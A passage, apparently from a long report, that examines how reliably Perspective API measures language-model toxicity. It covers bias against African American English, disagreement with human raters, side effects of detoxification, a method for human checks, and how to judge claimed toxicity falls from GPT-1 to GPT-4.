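| CTRL, unprompted | 0.12 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. For prompts, the correlation is 0.16, so dialect accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores. The difference in scores between AAE and other texts can still be large if few of the texts are in AAE.

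Suppose that a share q of the prompts is in AAE and the rest is not. If r is the correlation and σ is the standard deviation of the scores, the average AAE prompt scores higher than the average other prompt by

rσ / √(q(1 − q)).

For the prompts, r is 0.16 and σ is 0.27. The last column below shows how much the gap adds to the average score of all prompts:

| Share of prompts in AAE | Gap in average score | Increase in overall average |
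|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.43 | 0.004 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.043 |

If African American English (AAE) is rare, each text in the dialect could score far higher than other text while the overall average hardly changes. The small effect on the average is reassuring for someone who only wants a model's average score, but it doesn't show how the API treats AAE. The table's figures are also accurate only if the dialect detector correctly labels each text as AAE or not. Random detection errors would weaken the correlation and make the gap in scores look too small, while the detector's reliance on rude words would make the gap look too large.

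The effect may be greater for metrics based on the highest score. Suppose that 5% of model A's continuations and 1% of model B's are in AAE, and that these continuations score 0.20 higher on average. This raises A's average score by only 0.008 more than B's. But if each continuation has the same independent chance of being in AAE, then with 25 continuations per prompt, A will write at least one in AAE for 72% of prompts and B for 22%, which gives A many more chances to get a high maximum score. As with identity terms, training a model to avoid the dialect could lower its toxicity figure without making it less abusive.

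Gehman and colleagues present the correlations as evidence that the API falsely flags AAE, but the correlations don't establish this because the team didn't have people judge the AAE texts separately. AAE may also appear more often in web text such as song lyrics or quotations about violence, and the API might give such text high scores in any dialect.

Profanity could also explain part of the result. Among the prompts, its correlation with toxicity is 0.43, much stronger than AAE's 0.16. If profanity were the only link between dialect and score, the correlation between AAE and profanity would have to be about 0.37 (0.43 × 0.37 ≈ 0.16). Gehman and colleagues don't report that correlation, so readers can't tell how much of the association between AAE and toxicity remains after accounting for profanity.

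### Separating dialect from swearing and topic

Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tried to separate these influences. They copied more than 1,800 entries from *Black Talk*, a dictionary of AAE, and counted how often the expressions appeared in three sources:

- 500 tweets, half of them in AAE according to the Blodgett detector
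- automatic captions from 634 YouTube film reviews, each with a single speaker
- transcripts of interviews with African Americans in several US cities and with white speakers in central Ohio

The film reviews help to control for topic, since all the speakers discuss acclaimed films. The team also used regression to estimate the effect of AAE expressions while holding constant the number of swear words, sexual terms, parts of speech and other features. More AAE expressions were associated with higher Perspective scores in all three sources.

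In the tweets, the coefficient for AAE expressions was 0.22, compared with 0.86 for swearing. Each coefficient corresponds to a move from the lowest count in the dataset to the highest. If the coefficients are on the log-odds scale, as is usual in logistic regression, such a move would raise a score from 0.25 to 0.29 for AAE expressions and from 0.25 to 0.44 for swearing. The team also repeated the analysis without texts containing swear words and found no significant difference in the results.

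This is better evidence than the simple correlations, but the count of expressions is a questionable measure of dialect. The white speakers from Ohio and the African American interviewees both used about one "AAE expression" per sentence. The dictionary probably includes many ordinary words that have an additional meaning in AAE, and counting them doesn't show which meaning a speaker intended. The regression on the interviews may therefore measure the effect of certain informal words rather than AAE.

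The score distributions are also mixed. The top fifth of tweets without AAE expressions had scores starting at about 0.25, compared with about 0.55 for tweets with at least one. In the interviews, Perspective API was the only machine-learning tool in the study that did not give consistently higher scores to sentences with AAE expressions.

Comparing sentences with the same meaning controls for topic. Resende and colleagues give "I can't forget you" and "Cant fuhgit you", which scored 0.04 and 0.24. Neither version contains a swear word or names a group, so the spelling must account for most of the difference. In another pair, "All my friends on the porch and never in the house" scored 0.24, while a version with the reclaimed slur and two respelled words scored 0.79. The respelled sentence in the first pair was still well below the usual cut-off of 0.5, and the slur probably caused most of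 the increase in the second pair.

The team also searched its transcripts for pairs of sentences with similar meanings but very different scores. In the interviews, the sentence with the worse score had more AAE expressions in 77% of the pairs and fewer in 12%. In the film reviews, the shares were 48% and 37%. These figures combine Perspective API with five other tools, so they don't show how often Perspective API alone made the error. Sentence length may also explain part of the pattern, because a longer sentence can contain both more of the listed expressions and more material that raises its score.

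Resende and colleagues don't say when they scored their texts, but they cite Jigsaw's website as it stood in January 2023. If they scored the texts around then, the bias remained after the updates that lowered many RealToxicityPrompts scores. The size of the bias may have changed since 2018, but we can't tell by how much because the two teams tested different texts.

Researchers could run a cleaner test while the service is still running. They could ask AAE speakers to rewrite a few hundred harmless language-model continuations, changing the spelling in one version, the grammar in another and the vocabulary in a third. Other AAE speakers could confirm that the meaning hadn't changed or become offensive. Any consistent difference between the versions' scores would then come from the changed dialect feature.

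### Whose judgement the scores follow

Annotators may disagree about AAE because of their own backgrounds and beliefs. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of this. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, 270 of them in AAE. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each of the 571 posts.

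The researchers scored the 571 posts with Perspective API in October 2021 and compared the scores with ratings from different groups of annotators. For AAE posts, the correlation was 0.08 higher with white annotators' ratings of how racist a post was than with Black annotators' ratings (p = 0.07). The difference was 0.07 for ratings of offensiveness, which is closer to what the API is supposed to measure. Neither difference was significant at the 5% level.

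This is weak evidence that the API favours white annotators' judgement. If the Black annotators disagreed more among themselves, the scores would correlate less with their ratings even if both groups gave every post the same average rating. The team made 80 such comparisons, covering ten traits, four types of post and two kinds of rating. Twenty had p-values below 0.1, whereas chance alone would produce about eight. Some of the 20 probably reflect a real pattern, but any single result near p = 0.07 could easily be chance. Swayamdipta and her co-authors describe this part of their work as a pilot.

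Annotators who believed strongly in a single correct way to use English gave AAE posts racism ratings that followed the API's scores more closely than other annotators' ratings did, by 0.14 (p = 0.003). The team doesn't explain the corresponding difference between women and men, which was 0.22 (p < 0.001).

Neither study found a significant difference between Black and white annotators in how offensive they considered AAE posts. In the larger study, conservative annotators and those with more traditional values rated these posts as more offensive than other annotators did. Hiring more Black annotators might therefore change the labels less than choosing annotators who know the dialect, or telling annotators about the dialect.

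### Why outsiders can't trace the cause

Similar problems affect languages other than English. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Bias*, found that German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines had a median toxicity score of 0.132, while machine translations of them into English had a median of 0.012. Rudeness lost in translation probably doesn't explain the gap, because Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation, and translating Italian tweets into German produced a similar gap. At a cut-off of 0.7, a moderator would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation. A few exact scores also recurred unusually often in German, which suggests a fault in the model. The researchers checked whether particular words or characters were responsible, but found no explanation. Scores can also be too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi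 word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

Outsiders can measure these gaps by changing the language or spelling of the text they send to the API and comparing the scores. To find the cause, they would also have to change the training data or labels and retrain the classifier, which only Jigsaw can do.

Hartmann and colleagues identify three possible sources of bias in scores for AAE: the annotators' backgrounds, Jigsaw's instructions to them, and the texts they labelled. Annotators may have mislabelled harmless AAE comments. Or they may have labelled every comment correctly, but the data may have contained too little harmless AAE, much as it contained too few harmless uses of "gay". Either way, the classifier could learn to give AAE higher scores. Researchers can't tell from the API's output alone which explanation is correct, and Jigsaw hasn't documented its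 annotators' demographics or beliefs.

The data that Jigsaw published may be enough to produce a bias against AAE, without anything specific to its private training set. Resende and colleagues tested Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier trained on datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions. Its scores also rose with the number of AAE expressions in the tweets and interviews, even after controlling for swearing. It gave "Cant fuhgit you" a score of 0.76, against 0.03 for the standard spelling. These results don't show whether the labels or the choice of comments caused the bias. Researchers could investigate by asking AAE speakers to relabel the AAE comments in the public data, training one classifier on the old labels and another on the new ones, and comparing their scores.

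## Whether human raters agree, and what happens when models are trained to score well

RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al.) reports in a footnote a small human check of Perspective API's scores. Three of the researchers judged 100 web documents and 100 texts written by GPT-2. They agreed with the API on 88% of the web documents but only 80% of the GPT-2 texts. Their judgements also correlated more strongly with the API's scores for the web documents (0.83) than for the GPT-2 texts (0.65).

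With 100 texts, an agreement rate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The gap between 80% and 88% has a margin of about ten points, so the agreement rates alone don't show that the API does worse on machine-written text. Chance is less likely to explain the drop in correlation. But correlation also falls when the scores in a sample are more alike, and the footnote doesn't give the spread of scores in either sample.

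The footnote also leaves out the direction of the errors. The API would agree with the raters 80% of the time whether it wrongly flagged 20 harmless texts or missed 20 toxic ones, but the first error would raise a model's toxicity figure and the second would lower it. The check shows that the API's scores were substantially related to human judgement in 2020, but it doesn't justify relying on small differences between models.

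### Agreement on chatbot replies

*Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger check, using chatbots trained on conversations, such as BlenderBot and DialoGPT. Three of the researchers labelled 950 sentences, including the chatbots' replies and the messages that prompted them. They report 92.9% agreement with the API, which sounds better than the figure for GPT-2.

However, they also report that only 53% of the sentences the API flagged were toxic according to the majority of the raters, and that the API caught 64% of the toxic ones. If the 92.9% also refers to the majority label, the counts must be roughly these:

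| | API flags it | API doesn't flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters say toxic | 47 | 26 | 73 |
| Raters say not toxic | 41 | 836 | 877 |

These counts also reproduce the team's reported correlation of 0.54, so they are probably close to the real ones. A classifier that never flagged anything would have agreed with the raters on 877 of the 950 sentences, or 92.3%. When toxic text is rare, a high agreement rate is very weak evidence that a classifier can find it.

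Si and colleagues conclude that the API is "accurate enough for the sake of our evaluation". That is reasonable for roughly estimating how often toxic text occurs, because false positives and false negatives partly cancel out. The API flagged 88 sentences, and the raters considered 73 toxic. But the API would be a poor way to decide which particular replies were toxic. The raters also didn't fully agree among themselves. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.63, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

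The team also found that the API agreed with another classifier, ToxicBert, 96% of the time. But ToxicBert did slightly worse than the API against the human labels, so this agreement doesn't show that either is right. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that the API's scores for tweets correlated at 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation service. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it may well share the API's mistakes.

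### Why newer models are harder to check

Newer models produce so little openly toxic text that a random sample may contain nothing for raters to disagree about. In *Open-Source Large Language Models as Multilingual Crowdworkers* (2025), people rated model-written dialogues on a scale where 5 means "not toxic at all", and the average was about 4.7. A language model used as an automatic rater gave every dialogue a 5. Because its scores didn't vary, the researchers couldn't calculate a correlation with the human ratings.

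Perspective scores can bunch together in the same way. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) measured the toxicity of what models wrote about images of people, taking the highest score in each set of matched images. When the images varied in body type and gender, 90% of these maximum scores for GPT-4o were at or below 0.18 for every prompt, so a cut-off of 0.5 would give readers little information about such text.

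A low score also doesn't mean a text is acceptable by other standards. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) lists continuations on which the API and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, differ most. In one, Tulu-2-DPO-70B, a model trained on human preferences, discusses buying marijuana seeds. Llama Guard gives it 0.93 and Perspective API 0.08. The text isn't rude, so the API's score fits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, but a developer who reported it as a general safety score would mislead readers.

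### Detoxification and human ratings

The most informative human check comes from DeepMind. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, wanted to know whether people would notice the improvements that automatic scores reported. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text, and tried to make its output less toxic in three ways:

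- *Training filter:* they removed documents that scored above a limit on Perspective API, then trained a new model on the rest. They tried limits of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.
- *Output filter:* the model wrote up to four continuations, stopping when a separate classifier scored one below 0.01. If none passed, they used the one with the lowest score.
- *PPLM:* the steering method from the original RealToxicityPrompts study.

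They then ran the RealToxicityPrompts test with 25 continuations per prompt:

| Intervention | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Output filter | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
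| All three | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

For the human ratings, the team allowed continuations of up to 100 tokens and removed unfinished sentences at the end. A cut-off word, such as one reduced to its first three letters, "ass", can mislead both people and classifiers. At least three of 49 annotators rated each text. They saw the prompt and the continuation, and judged whether the continuation added to the toxicity.

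A random sample would have contained few high scores, so the team selected 300 texts per system by score: 35% from the range 0 to 0.25, 35% from 0.25 to 0.5, and 15% from each of the two higher ranges. They then weighted the ratings to correct for this selection.

Human toxicity ratings fell too. Systems with lower average API scores generally had lower average human ratings, so detoxification did more than lower the classifier's scores. Agreement among the annotators was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

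But after strong detoxification, annotators judged most of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Welbl and colleagues give examples including a description of a Belgian-style ale (0.90), a passage about salmon and oysters (0.90) and an advertisement for music software called "Idiot B+" (0.81).

The rank correlation between human ratings and API scores was 0.49 for the original model, 0.30 after the strictest training filter, and 0.17 with the output filter added. It returned to 0.49 when the team also used PPLM, so agreement didn't fall with every intervention. The evidence for all three interventions combined is thin, because the team had only three texts in the top score range to show annotators.

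The human ratings also suggest that the API exaggerates the difference in toxicity between AAE and white-aligned English prompts. When the team used tweets as prompts, the original model's toxicity probability was 0.72 for tweets in AAE and 0.59 for those in white-aligned English, but average human toxicity was almost the same, at 0.11 and 0.10. The comparison isn't exact, because toxicity probability depends on the most toxic of many continuations, while the human figure is an average. With 100 texts per group, the ratings could also have missed a real difference of several percentage points.

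### Why false alarms dominate what is left

Detoxification removes toxic text, but harmless text that the classifier misreads can remain. Suppose that a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 continuations, it would produce these results:

| Share of continuations that are toxic | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged texts that are harmless |
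|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 90 | 10% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 55% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 93% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows, but only the correct alarms fall with the amount of toxic text.

False alarms also limit how low measured toxicity can go. If a model never wrote anything toxic but the classifier flagged 1% of its continuations, its toxicity probability with 25 continuations would still be about 0.22. The best systems in the DeepMind study reached 0.01, so the API's false alarm rate on their text must have been much lower than 1%. If all prompts carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.01 would mean about four flagged continuations in 10,000. A further improvement at that level could come entirely from removing harmless text that the API wrongly flags.

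The output filter makes this more likely. Most continuations that pass it have a low score from the separate classifier, so a high score from Perspective API usually means that the two classifiers disagree. One of them is more likely to be wrong about such a text than about a text they both flag.

After filtering, identity terms appeared in a larger share of the continuations that still scored above 0.5. For the original model, 4.1% of continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. After the strictest training filter, the share among high-scoring continuations rose to 30.2%. For "muslim", it rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. These shares include both toxic continuations and false alarms. When one of the researchers read 50 of the continuations, 32% seemed to be false alarms, 34% seemed toxic, and the rest were unclear.

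*Whispering Experts* (2024) tested whether people could see the effect of a later detoxification method, AURA. Five annotators compared each pair of continuations, one written with AURA and one without. On average, they judged AURA's continuation less toxic in 35% of comparisons and the original's in 14%, and saw no difference in the other 51%. AURA therefore reduced toxicity, but when toxicity fell, the text also became less coherent more often.

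### What detoxification does to other text

A model can also get a lower toxicity score by becoming worse at writing about certain people or in certain dialects. Researchers often measure this with perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th of n tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ).

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

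*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four detoxification methods on a medium-sized GPT-2: further training on non-toxic text (DAPT), PPLM, GeDi, and output filtering, which keeps the least toxic of ten continuations.

They trained the methods on Civil Comments, then measured perplexity on tweets in white-aligned English, versions of the same tweets in African American English (AAE), and tweets that mention minorities. They left out output filtering because it doesn't change the model's predictions. Perplexity rose on all three kinds of harmless text, but it rose more on the AAE tweets and the tweets that mention minorities. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on white-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities.

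Stronger detoxification widened the gap. Before any intervention, perplexity on AAE was about three times as high as on white-aligned English. At GeDi's strongest tested setting, it was almost 400 times as high. The ratio is so large partly because perplexity is exponential. The average difference in log-probability per token grew from about 1.1 to 6.0. The result also comes from an extreme setting, so it doesn't describe detoxified models in general.

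Xu and colleagues blame biased toxicity labels, whose causes the earlier sections discuss. Another possible cause is that the methods learned from news comments, which may resemble tweets in white-aligned English more than those in AAE. The DeepMind study's training filter removed documents from C4 without adding text from another source, yet its models' predictions also worsened more for AAE than for white-aligned English, so the documents the classifier removed are likely part of the explanation.

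The GPT-2 study also used Perspective API to select the "non-toxic" tweets for its test. If the API wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African American English or about minorities, those tweets were left out, and the study may have missed some of the damage.

Crowd workers who compared 30-token continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original GPT-2 also saw a decline in quality. Every method reduced toxicity, but all except DAPT made the text less fluent. Quality fell further for prompts in AAE, especially in how well the continuations stayed on topic.

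In contrast, annotators in the DeepMind study noticed little change in grammar or comprehensibility. They rated each text by itself and mostly saw prompts from ordinary web pages, so they could have missed a loss that appears in direct comparisons or with AAE prompts. Other measures did show a loss. The 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted C4 text about as well as a 417-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data.

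### When one classifier filters, labels and grades

Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers' use of Perspective API as circular. Developers remove the documents it flags from their training data, and researchers use its scores as labels to train other classifiers or steer language models. They then evaluate the resulting models with the same API. A mistake in the scores can go unnoticed at every step because each step relies on the same scores.

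Suppose that a developer filters a model's training data with the API, and that the filter changes what the model writes as follows:

| Type of continuation | Before filtering | After filtering | Does the API flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open insults | 2% | 0.2% | Yes |
| Harmless text about gay people that the API misreads | 1% | 0.1% | Yes |
| Hate without rude words | 1% | 1% | No |

According to the API, the toxic share of continuations falls from 3% to 0.3%, a 90% reduction, but the share that is actually toxic falls from 3% to 1.2%, a 60% reduction. Losing harmless text about gay people improves the API's score, and the remaining hate doesn't affect it.

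The developer could find both errors by asking people to read the output. Using a different classifier helps less if it was trained on similar labels. The DeepMind team deliberately used a separate classifier for its output filter, but trained it on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had labelled.

Checking the API against human raters can also be partly circular. The DeepMind annotators used slightly adapted versions of Jigsaw's instructions, so their ratings can show whether the API's scores for a model's text are consistent with those instructions, but not whether the instructions define toxicity well.

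Using the API both to filter training data and to grade output makes improvements look larger or cleaner than they are, but they can still be real. In the DeepMind study, which used the API in both ways, human ratings confirmed that the systems had become less toxic.

### The API as a cheap first measure

Human ratings can't replace automatic scores everywhere. A full RealToxicityPrompts run produces 2.5 million continuations for a single model. If three people rated each one at 30 seconds per rating, the work would take about 62,500 hours.

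Welbl and colleagues consider automatic scores useful as a first, low-cost indication of toxicity, particularly for research on narrow steering methods. Their results support this, since large differences in API scores generally matched differences in human ratings. In *Benchmarking LLMs in Political Content Text-Annotation* (2024), the API also came closer to human coders than any of the GPT models or open-source language models tested, provided the researchers lowered its cut-off from 0.7 to 0.55.

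The API is useful for finding large differences and for choosing texts for people to read. When two models both have very low scores, or one was trained using the API, human raters should decide which is less toxic.

### How to run a human check

The aim is to estimate how much toxic text each model writes and what kinds of mistakes the classifier makes. A team could proceed as follows:

1. Collect continuations from every model on the same prompts and score them all at the same time.
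2. Divide each model's continuations into score ranges and record what share falls into each. Then sample at random within each range, including the lowest. A sample of only flagged texts can't reveal what the classifier missed.
3. Draw extra texts that mention social groups or use AAE, and analyse these separately so that they don't distort the main estimate.
4. Show raters the prompt and the full continuation, but hide the score and the name of the model. Ask them to judge what the continuation adds.
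5. Decide beforehand how to treat quotations, neutral reports of violence, satire and reclaimed slurs. The DeepMind annotators found all of these ambiguous.
6. Have at least three people rate each text, including some who know the dialects in the sample. Let them stop or switch tasks, because the work is unpleasant: 62% of the DeepMind annotators said it affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic text.

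With a smaller budget, raters can all label the same part of the sample and split the rest. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), two people reviewed 1,874 conversations that an automatic system had selected. Both read the same 200, discussed their disagreements and divided up the rest. They changed 155 labels from non-toxic to toxic and only 14 the other way, so the system's main problem in this set was missed toxicity, which a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

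The number of texts raters need to read depends on the question. Reading 100 flagged texts gives the share of false alarms to within about ten percentage points, and reading 400 gives it to within five. Raters need to read more low-scoring texts because these make up most of the output. If they find nothing toxic among n texts from a score range, the true rate in that range could still be as high as about 3/n, or 1% for 300 texts.

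To estimate the overall rate, multiply the toxic share in each range by that range's share of all continuations, then add the results. For example:

| Score | Share of continuations | Texts read | Judged toxic | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 95% | 400 | 2 | 0.48% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 4% | 100 | 8 | 0.32% |
| 0.5 or more | 1% | 100 | 40 | 0.40% |

The estimated rate of toxic text is 1.2%, close to the 1% that the API flagged. But the API flagged only a third of the toxic text, and 60% of what it flagged was harmless. The estimate has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, nearly all of it from texts in the lowest score range. Two models checked this way would have to differ by about one percentage point for the difference to be convincing. To compare models with lower rates, the team would need to read many more low-scoring texts.

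The published results should include:

- how many texts the team sampled from each range, and the range's share of all continuations
- the instructions, the number of raters and what is known about their backgrounds
- agreement among raters, using a measure that corrects for chance
- false alarms and missed toxic texts as separate counts
- the estimated toxic share for each model, with its margin of error
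- separate results for texts that mention social groups and for texts in AAE
- the texts themselves with every individual rating, so that others can apply a different definition or test another classifier

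## Judging claims that toxicity fell between model generations

Developers often report that a new language model is less toxic than the one it replaces. These claims compare two figures, and the comparison can mislead even if the researchers calculated both figures correctly. Readers can ask five questions about it:

1. Did the same version of the classifier score both models? In practice, this means that the researchers scored both sets of text at about the same time.
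2. Did both models go through the same protocol, with the same prompts, number and length of continuations, sampling settings and metric?
3. Did the models write comparable kinds of text, or did one continue sentences while the other replied as an assistant?
4. Did people read a sample of text from both models?
5. Is the fall larger than the classifier's errors could produce?

A paper's methods section should answer the first four. The fifth takes some arithmetic.

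### How classifier errors change the size of a fall

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of toxic texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-toxic texts that it leaves unflagged. The texts it flags are a mixture of real toxicity and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives the standard correction:

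true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The table applies this to a model whose toxic fraction is really 5%. The inputs are illustrative, not measurements of Perspective API:

| What changes | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 0.70 | 0.97 | 6.4% |
| The new model writes less toxic text | 1% | 0.70 | 0.97 | 3.7% |
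| An update to the classifier removes false alarms | 5% | 0.70 | 0.995 | 4.0% |
| The new model's toxic text is more polite | 5% | 0.25 | 0.97 | 4.1% |

In the second row, the model has become 80% less toxic, but the observed rate falls by only 42% because the false alarms remain. In the last two rows, the model is as toxic as before, but the observed rate falls almost as far. A reader who sees only "6.4% to 4%" can't tell which of these happened.

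Applying the correction with an outdated specificity makes the error worse. If a researcher corrects the 4.0% in the third row using the old specificity of 0.97, the estimated true rate is 1.5%. The researcher would then report a 70% fall in toxicity for a model that hadn't changed.

The correction also needs very precise inputs. With the starting values, an error of one percentage point in the specificity moves the estimated true rate by about 1.4 points. To measure a specificity of 0.97 to within half a point, people would have to identify about 4,500 harmless texts from the model and count how many the classifier flags, which is more reading than most toxicity studies involve.

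Even without these measurements, the observed rate limits the number of false alarms, as it did for DeepMind's detoxified models. If the observed rate is 1%, assuming a specificity of 0.97 gives a negative true rate, so the actual specificity on that model's text must be higher.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

The original RealToxicityPrompts study compared three generations of OpenAI's models using the same protocol. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had similar toxicity probabilities on non-toxic prompts, at 0.48 and 0.50. With more than 77,000 prompts, the 0.02 gap is larger than sampling error but far too small to matter given the classifier's errors. Gehman and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 resembled GPT-2 because OpenAI had designed its training data to be similar.

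Toxicity probability fell from 0.60 for GPT-1 to 0.48 for GPT-2. The two models were about the same size, and the researchers ran the same test on both for the same paper. They attribute GPT-1's higher figure to its training data, a large collection of English books that also scored high for toxicity.

This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence that both the books and the model were highly toxic came from Perspective API. If it wrongly scores something common in fiction as toxic, both results would be inflated. If every prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.60 would mean that 3.6% of GPT-1's continuations scored as toxic, and 0.48 would mean 2.6% for GPT-2. One extra false alarm per hundred GPT-1 continuations would account for the whole fall. The researchers checked 100 of GPT-2's texts by hand but report no such check for GPT-1.

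### InstructGPT and GPT-3

OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 to follow instructions, first on answers written by people. It then had people rank the model's answers, trained a second model on those rankings to predict which answers people would prefer, and adjusted the language model to produce answers that the second model rated highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compares InstructGPT with GPT-3 on RealToxicityPrompts, and it comes closest of the studies here to passing all five questions.

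The team drew 5,000 prompts, spread roughly evenly across the range of prompt toxicity, and had each model write one continuation per prompt. The models always chose the most probable next token and stopped at the first line break. Each model did this with no instruction, with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased, and with an instruction to be biased and offensive. For the largest models, the average toxicity scores were:

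| Instruction | GPT-3 | Trained on written answers only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT scored 16% lower on toxicity than GPT-3 when both were instructed to be respectful, but the two scored the same without an instruction. At the two smaller model sizes, the reductions were 15% and 12% with the respectful instruction and practically none without it, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

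In its summary of the work, OpenAI says that InstructGPT produces about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. This is consistent with the 16%, because a count of toxic outputs can fall faster than an average score. But a reader who remembers "25% less toxic" and forgets the instruction to be respectful will misjudge how the model behaves by default.

The company also asked its own labellers to rate continuations of 1,729 of the prompts. They scored toxicity from 0 to 2 and judged whether each continuation was more or less toxic than they expected from its prompt. Like the API, they rated InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 when the models were given the respectful instruction, and about the same without it. These raters worked for the developer, but they didn't depend on Perspective API, so neither score drift nor the API's particular mistakes can explain their result.

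The raters judged the version trained only on written answers the least toxic of the three models, but they liked its continuations least and found that they fitted the prompts worst. The team suspects that this version wrote very short or broken text. Toxicity scores alone would not have shown the problem, because a model can lower its score by writing less.

Training mainly changed how closely the model followed the instruction. GPT-3's average toxicity score hardly moved when the instruction asked for respect and rose by only 0.05 when it asked for offence. InstructGPT's average fell by 0.04 with the respectful instruction and rose by 0.17 with the offensive one. A claim about InstructGPT's toxicity means little unless readers know which instruction came before the prompts.

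### Later versions of GPT-3

OpenAI released further instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, including text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. HELM tested both along with the original model, called davinci, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the continuations in April 2023. That removes score drift from the comparison:

| Model | Toxic fraction, non-toxic prompts | Toxic fraction, toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts |
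|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 0.027 | 0.100 | 0.219 | 0.357 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.025 | 0.101 | 0.208 | 0.363 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.010 | 0.067 | 0.159 | 0.258 |

Toxicity fell from davinci to text-davinci-003, but not from davinci to text-davinci-002. On non-toxic prompts, the toxic fraction dropped by 63%. The share of these prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 9.4% to 4.4%, which is well outside the sampling error for almost 800 prompts.

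HELM's published figures would have exaggerated the improvement. On non-toxic prompts, they put the toxic fraction at 0.034 for davinci and 0.010 for text-davinci-003, a fall of 71%. Davinci's score was out of date, and rescoring lowered it, but text-davinci-003's stayed at 0.010.

The rescored comparison still has two weaknesses. Nobody rated the continuations, and part of the fall could come from repetition, which lowers HELM's figures, because instruction-tuned models often give less varied answers than base models. Anyone with HELM's files could count each model's distinct continuations, but until someone does, the size of the change is less certain than its direction.

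### GPT-4's 0.73% and GPT-3.5's 6.48%

The best-known claim of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which states that GPT-4 produces toxic generations on RealToxicityPrompts 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

The wording suggests that the figure is the fraction of continuations classified as toxic. But the passage omits the classifier, the cut-off, the scoring date, the number of continuations, which prompts OpenAI used and what instruction came before them. RealToxicityPrompts is a set of prompts, so using it doesn't prove that Perspective API did the scoring, although that was the usual choice.

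The fall is still probably real. OpenAI presumably tested both models in the same way for the same report. Even if it scored only 300 continuations from each, about 19 would have been toxic for GPT-3.5 and 2 for GPT-4, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. False alarms probably don't explain the fall either. The classifier flagged only about 0.7% of GPT-4's text, so it wrongly flagged at most about that share of GPT-4's harmless text. If the rate was similar for GPT-3.5, nearly all of the 6.48% was really toxic. The rate could have been higher for GPT-3.5, for instance if its harmless text contained more swearing, but it would have had to be many times higher to remove the gap.

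The cause of the fall is much harder to identify. In the same passage, OpenAI reports that it made GPT-4 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. A model with that training may decline to continue some toxic prompts, which would lower its toxic fraction even if the continuations it did write were no less toxic.

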